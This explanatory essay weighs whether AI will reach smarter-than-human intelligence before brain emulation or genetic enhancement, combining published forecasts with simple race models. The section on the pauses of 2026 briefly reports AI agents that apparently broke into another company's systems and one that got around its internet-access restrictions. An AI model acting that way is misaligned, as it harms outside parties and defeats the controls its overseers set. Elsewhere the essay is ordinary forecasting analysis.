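One way to classify a case is to assign it to the AI route if the same people with older software could not have reached the same level. Brilliant mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis before, but the AI was new in 2026. Another rule goes by the form of the system, so any team with people in it counts as a group and anyone with an implant counts as an interface.

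The choice makes a large difference to the totals. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| What arrives first | Probability | Route, by source of the gain | Route, by form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI working alone | 45% | AI | AI |
| Teams of people and AI | 30% | AI | Groups |
| People with implants connected to AI | 5% | AI | Interfaces |
| People with implants but no AI | 1% | Interfaces | Interfaces |
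| Groups without AI | 2% | Groups | Groups |
| Brain emulation or genetic enhancement | 17% | Unchanged | Unchanged |

AI's chance of arriving first is 80% if we classify cases by the source of the gain in intelligence and 45% if we classify them by the form the intelligence takes, even though we expect the same events either way. Splitting the credit for the two mixed cases equally would give 62.5%.

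Classifying by the source of the gain makes more sense for a forecast, because it identifies the technology whose progress would lead to smarter-than-human intelligence. But gains made with AI shouldn't automatically be attributed to AI. If a new way of organising people let them do far more with the same AI that everyone else had, the gain should be attributed to the organisation. An implant connected to an AI should count as a separate route only if its user clearly outperforms an equally able person using the same AI through a screen and keyboard.

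## How much of the probability belongs to AI?

If we credit each gain in intelligence to the technology behind it, implants and organised groups have little chance of coming first without AI. The serious alternatives are brain emulation and genetic enhancement, and neither is likely to produce a mind smarter than the best humans before the late 2040s. AI's share of the probability therefore depends more on whether something delays it for decades than on whether it arrives in 2028 or 2038.

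### Forecasts of which route comes first

Very few people have directly forecast which route will come first. The main attempt is *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), a question on Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can submit forecasts. By October 2025, 434 forecasters had together given emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. On a related question, 173 forecasters gave a median date of November 2073 for the first full emulation of a human brain, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2042 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2207.

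A 25% chance of emulation before 2042 and a 1% chance of it coming first can both be right if forecasters expect AI to arrive well before 2042, and perhaps to do much of the work of emulating a brain. A year later, Metaculus forecasters gave "mind uploading" a 0.5% chance of happening before AGI, though only 92 people had answered.

The emulation question covers only digital minds, so it leaves out genetic enhancement, implants and organised groups. If enhanced people surpassed everyone else in 2050 and then built an AI in 2055, the answer would be no, just as it would be if AI had come first without their help. The 1% means that forecasters strongly favour AI over emulation, but it does not measure AI's lead over genetic enhancement, for which no comparable forecast seems to exist.

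The rules of Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* also favour AI, because the question resolves as ambiguous if neither kind of mind exists by 2060. Forecasters can therefore ignore every future in which neither arrives by then, although emulation has its best chance of coming first in those futures.

### Building a forecast from parts

The Uncertain Future, a web application from about 2009, let people build a forecast piece by piece. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues presented it in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009) as an alternative to forecasting with a single detailed story. People tend to trust a story too much when they can picture it. If a story has five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the whole story has a 33% chance of coming true.

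The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* explains how the application modelled its users' beliefs in four parts. Users estimated whether human-level AI is possible and how long it would take if nothing unusual happened. They also estimated how a nuclear war or other catastrophe might interrupt the research, and how "brain-boosting methods" might speed it up. For each quantity they entered a range of probabilities instead of a single guess, and the program calculated what their answers implied for the years up to 2070.

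It treated AI that copies the human brain separately from AI that programmers design from a theory of intelligence. For the first kind, one input was the computing power needed to model the brain. Suppose a model needs 100 times as much as a laboratory can afford today, and affordable computing power doubles every two years. The laboratory will have enough in about 13 years. If the model needs a million times as much, the wait is about 40 years. An error of a factor of 10,000 in the estimate of computing power therefore moves the date by only 27 years, which helps explain why such rough guesses can still produce a usable forecast.

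The Uncertain Future included genetic enhancement only as something that might speed up AI research. It left out the possibility that enhanced people might themselves be the first smarter-than-human intelligence. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes iterated embryo selection at length and cites a 2008 prediction by the Hinxton Group, a panel of experts, that scientists would make eggs and sperm from stem cells between 2013 and 2018. Scientists have so far fully managed this only in mice, which shows that alternatives to AI can also arrive later than forecast.

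### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Published dates for AGI range from next year to the second half of the century. Some of this spread comes from different definitions.

Metaculus asks forecasters about two AI systems. The weaker one has to do things that a typical college graduate finds easy, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*. These include solving the mathematics section of the SAT from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the stronger one has to pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. It also needs robotic abilities and high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, according to Longterm Wiki. An AI that was better at science than every scientist could therefore still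 fail because of poor robotic skills.

The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, uses milestones based on what an AI company would do. Its superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the milestone closest to smarter-than-human intelligence.

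In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. People must be able to buy the AI, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as a human worker.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | The weaker general AI | September 2027 |
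| Metaculus, October 2026 | The stronger general AI | November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats 90% of professionals | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The institute's dates are too early because they leave out the chance that no such AI arrives this century, which the median expert put at 20%. Including it lowers the probability of AGI to about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

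The AI Futures Project's forecast is the newest and most aggressive in the table. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Until then, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timelines, had put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that some people are overreacting to METR's findings. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow governments arriving within a year at about one in three at the current pace, according to a Japanese news article, Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026).

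None of these forecasters has a record that would justify relying on them alone. The Decoder reported a Metaculus median of January 2026 for the weaker system, a date that has passed. The Metaculus median for the stronger system was February 2033 in June 2026, so it moved more than two years closer in about four months. The institute's experts, by contrast, have underestimated progress. They predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, but METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecaster and concludes that none seems especially reliable, though every group has shortened its estimates. More data may not lead forecasters to agree, since Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions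 from the same evidence.

### A race between three routes

We can see how much these dates matter by imagining a race between AI, emulation and genetic enhancement, with median arrival times of 10, 45 and 50 years. These numbers are illustrative, but 45 years from 2026 is close to Metaculus's date for emulation, and 50 years is within the range of dates when genetically enhanced children might begin research.

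In the simplest version, each route has the same chance of arriving every year until it does. A median of 10 years then means a yearly chance of about 6.7%, while medians of 45 and 50 years mean about 1.5% and 1.4%. A route's share of first arrivals is proportional to one divided by its median:

AI's share = (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/45 + 1/50) = 70%

This version understates AI's share, because it gives emulation a 1.5% chance of succeeding next year, when researchers can't yet emulate a fly. Suppose instead that neither emulation nor genetics can arrive in the first 20 years, but that their medians stay the same. AI has a 75% chance of arriving during those 20 years. In the other 25% of cases, any of the three routes could arrive first from year 20 onward. Emulation is then 25 years from its median and genetics 30, so AI arrives first in (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/25 + 1/30), or 58%, of those cases. Its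 total share is 75% + 25% × 58%, or 89%.

| Median time until AI arrives | AI's share if rivals could arrive at any time | AI's share if rivals need at least 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 83% | 98% |
| 10 years | 70% | 89% |
| 25 years | 49% | 63% |
| 50 years | 32% | 40% |
| 100 years | 19% | 23% |

Metaculus's date for the stronger general AI is about four years away, which would put AI's share at 98% or higher. The institute's experts give a median date in the late 2050s, which would imply a share of only about 55%. People who agree about emulation and genetics can therefore still disagree widely about AI's share. The dates for emulation and genetics matter much less. With a median of 10 years for AI, making emulation's median ten years earlier lowers AI's share by only about two percentage points.

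The same model shows how much Metaculus's 2060 rule can distort a forecast. If AI has a median arrival time of 25 years and emulation is the only alternative, emulation comes first in 29% of all futures, but in only 21% of those where one of the two arrives by 2060.

Every route in the model also succeeds eventually. This overstates the chances of genetics, which may never produce smarter-than-human intelligence. Removing genetics raises AI's share from 89% to 93% when AI's median is 10 years, and from 63% to 71% when it is 25.

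### The routes affect one another

The race wrongly treats the three routes as independent. The Uncertain Future acknowledges a similar flaw in its own model. It treated the computing power and scan quality needed to copy a brain as separate unknowns, although both would be high if a copy had to include every neuron and low if a coarse model were enough. People who are too optimistic about technology in general will also predict dates that are too early for all three routes.

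An error that lengthens or shortens every timeline by the same factor doesn't change the order in which the routes arrive. If AI, emulation and genetics all take twice as long as expected, AI's share is still 89%. Only an error that affects one route more than the others can change that share.

AI tools could speed up emulation and genetics, AI's rivals, by tracing neurons in brain scans or finding the variants that influence intelligence. If they halved every waiting time for both, including the 20-year minimum, but did nothing for AI itself, AI's share would fall from 89% to 70%. This is unlikely, because better software cannot halve the time a child takes to grow up, and AI tools are at least as useful for AI research. If they halved AI's time as well, its share would return to 89%.

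Even AGI might not produce an emulation quickly. Metaculus forecasters give only a 4.5% chance that human mind uploading will have happened within five years of AGI, while their median forecast for the time between weak AGI and superintelligent AI is 28 months.

Progress on the other routes would also speed up AI. Better models of the brain could suggest new AI designs, and modestly enhanced children could become AI researchers long before anyone produced a person smarter than every existing human. Weak forms of enhancement would therefore tend to raise AI's share of the probability. A strong form that arrived all at once would come before smarter-than-human AI, but scientists would still have good reasons to build AI afterwards.

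### What would have to go wrong for AI?

The simplest way AI could fail to get there first is for technical progress to stall. In August 2026, before METR's findings, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 20% chance that by 2035 no AI would be good enough at coding for its developer to prefer it to human software engineers. The estimate from his model was about 10%, but he thought the model was overconfident. He would probably give a figure lower than 20% now. That milestone is well short of smarter-than-human intelligence.

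A stall in AI progress that ended in 2035 or 2040 wouldn't help the other routes much. AI would have to stay below the level of the best humans until at least the late 2040s for emulation to pass it, and probably until the 2060s for genetics. If the obstacle were a missing idea, thousands of researchers with enormous computing budgets would be looking for it the whole time. A stall would be more likely to last if the problem were money, because investors who lost hundreds of billions of dollars might not invest again for a generation. But researchers could then afford to rent the unused chips, which would help both emulation and smaller AI projects.

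A catastrophe could also stop AI research. A war that destroyed the few factories able to make the most advanced chips might set AI back by a decade or more. It would also set back emulation, which needs similar chips. Genetic enhancement would probably recover first, because it depends on fertility clinics and gene sequencing, which are cheaper and spread across many countries, though a poorer world might have little interest in funding it. If a catastrophe made all three routes impossible for 30 years and then left them with the yearly chances they would otherwise have had after year 20, AI would still be the most likely to arrive first, with a 58% share.

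The third possibility is that governments stop AI on purpose. The table shows how a halt beginning now would affect the race if AI has a median arrival time of 10 years and its rivals need at least 20. It assumes that AI makes no progress during the halt and afterwards has the same yearly chance of arriving as it would have had without the halt.

| Length of the halt | AI's share of first arrivals |
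|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| 1 year | 89% |
| 5 years | 85% |
| 10 years | 79% |
| 20 years | 58% |
| 30 years | 35% |
| 50 years | 13% |

AI remains more likely than not to come first unless the halt lasts more than 20 years. The table probably overstates how much a halt would help emulation, because a ban on large data centres would also cover the computers needed to run an emulated brain.

### The pauses of 2026

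AI companies did pause some of their work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, after the discovery that its agents had probably broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI went further and announced a pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

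Within about two months of the September pause, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Anthropic and Google also had new models out. The pauses were real and presumably expensive, but each company chose its own terms, stopped only part of its work and kept its staff and chips. A 20-year halt would last about 500 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause and would have to bind every company and government that could train a leading model.

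Companies and outside groups have since discussed ways to "pace" progress. In late November, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had published data on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and had proposed that developers use this measure to track progress. The measure could support an agreement to slow down. But in the race, even a slowdown that doubled AI's median from 5 years to 10 would lower AI's share only from 98% to 89%.

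A far worse accident than the one at Hugging Face could make governments willing to do much more. They have stopped dangerous or unpopular technologies before. No one has credibly claimed to have cloned a human being, although the cloned sheep Dolly was born in 1996. But cloning a person offers no military advantage and little profit, whereas a country that cheated on an AI ban could gain a lot of both.

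### The proposal to halt AI and enhance humans

Some people want human enhancement to come first. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen writes that, as he understands it, Yudkowsky mainly hopes that much smarter, enhanced people could use the halt to work out how to build a safe AI. Under this plan, enhancement would delay AI but eventually lead to it.

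Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement, gives several reasons to think it would lower the risk from AI. Good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones, just as helping a patient by surgery takes more skill than cutting one open. Developers also can't learn to make a superintelligence safe by trial and error if the first serious error kills everyone, so they must get the theory right in advance. If millions of exceptionally clever people were already curing diseases, the world would have less reason to gamble on AI. AI developers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously smarter and better informed than they were.

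Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is a "reversal test", a method Bostrom helped develop. If neither raising nor lowering people's intelligence would reduce the risk, the present level of intelligence would have to be exactly the best one, which would be an unlikely coincidence. But someone who shares Benson-Tilsen's fear of AI could reasonably say that a less intelligent humanity would be safer, at least for a while, because it would take longer to build a dangerous AI.

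The most serious objection to enhancing human intelligence is that many enhanced people would go to work for AI companies. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, list unsafe AI built by enhanced humans as one way that enhancement could raise the risk. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this could happen, but replies that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, fixing society is another hard problem that needs more intelligence. That is a reason to want enhanced people at some point, but it doesn't show that they would fix society before some of them built unsafe AI. He also thinks that smarter AI researchers would recognise the danger sooner, but today's researchers are already highly intelligent and disagree sharply about it.

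Barrett and Baum also point out that the technology for enhancement may not exist until after AI arrives. Enhanced children would need about 25 years to grow up and train, so a halt would have to start soon and last until at least the 2050s. Benson-Tilsen claims that enhancement would help ordinary people regulate a reckless minority, but that depends on making it widely available, which would take even longer. Under the proposal, genetics would therefore come first only if the halt had already succeeded for decades. The proposal doesn't give genetics a better chance if companies keep building AI.

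### From first arrival to impact

Arriving first doesn't guarantee a very large impact, so each route's first-arrival share has to be multiplied by its chance of having such an impact before another route overtakes it. Suppose that chance is 80% for AI, 50% for emulation and 20% for genetics.

Emulation gets a lower probability than AI because the first emulations would probably be few and expensive. In Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), the median forecast was that at most about 82,500 people would be uploaded in any five-year period. On a related question, 41 forecasters put the cost of running the first emulation at $7,620 for each hour it experiences, which is too expensive to replace ordinary workers. For comparison, 35 Metaculus forecasters expected the world economy to be growing at 7.4% a year five years after AGI, which is well short of explosive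 but would double output in about ten years. Genetics gets the lowest probability because enhanced people would be few at first and would each take decades to train.

| Assumption | AI's share of first arrivals | AI's share of very large impacts |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a median of 5 years | 98% | 99% |
| AI has a median of 10 years | 89% | 95% |
| AI has a median of 25 years | 63% | 79% |
| AI has a median of 10 years, but governments halt it for 30 | 35% | 54% |

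Someone unsure which of these futures to expect can average them. Giving 60% to a median of 5 years, 30% to a median of 25 years and 10% to a 30-year halt puts AI's share of first arrivals at 81%. If each future is also weighted by how likely it is to contain a very large impact, AI's share of those impacts is 91%. The 60/30/10 split is a judgment, and the 10% for a halt may be too high given how short the pauses of 2026 were. If genetics can't produce smarter-than-human intelligence, AI's share of first arrivals rises to 86%.

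If we instead credited enhanced or emulated scientists with the effects of any AI they later built, AI's share of the impact would fall from 91% towards 81%, its share of first arrivals.
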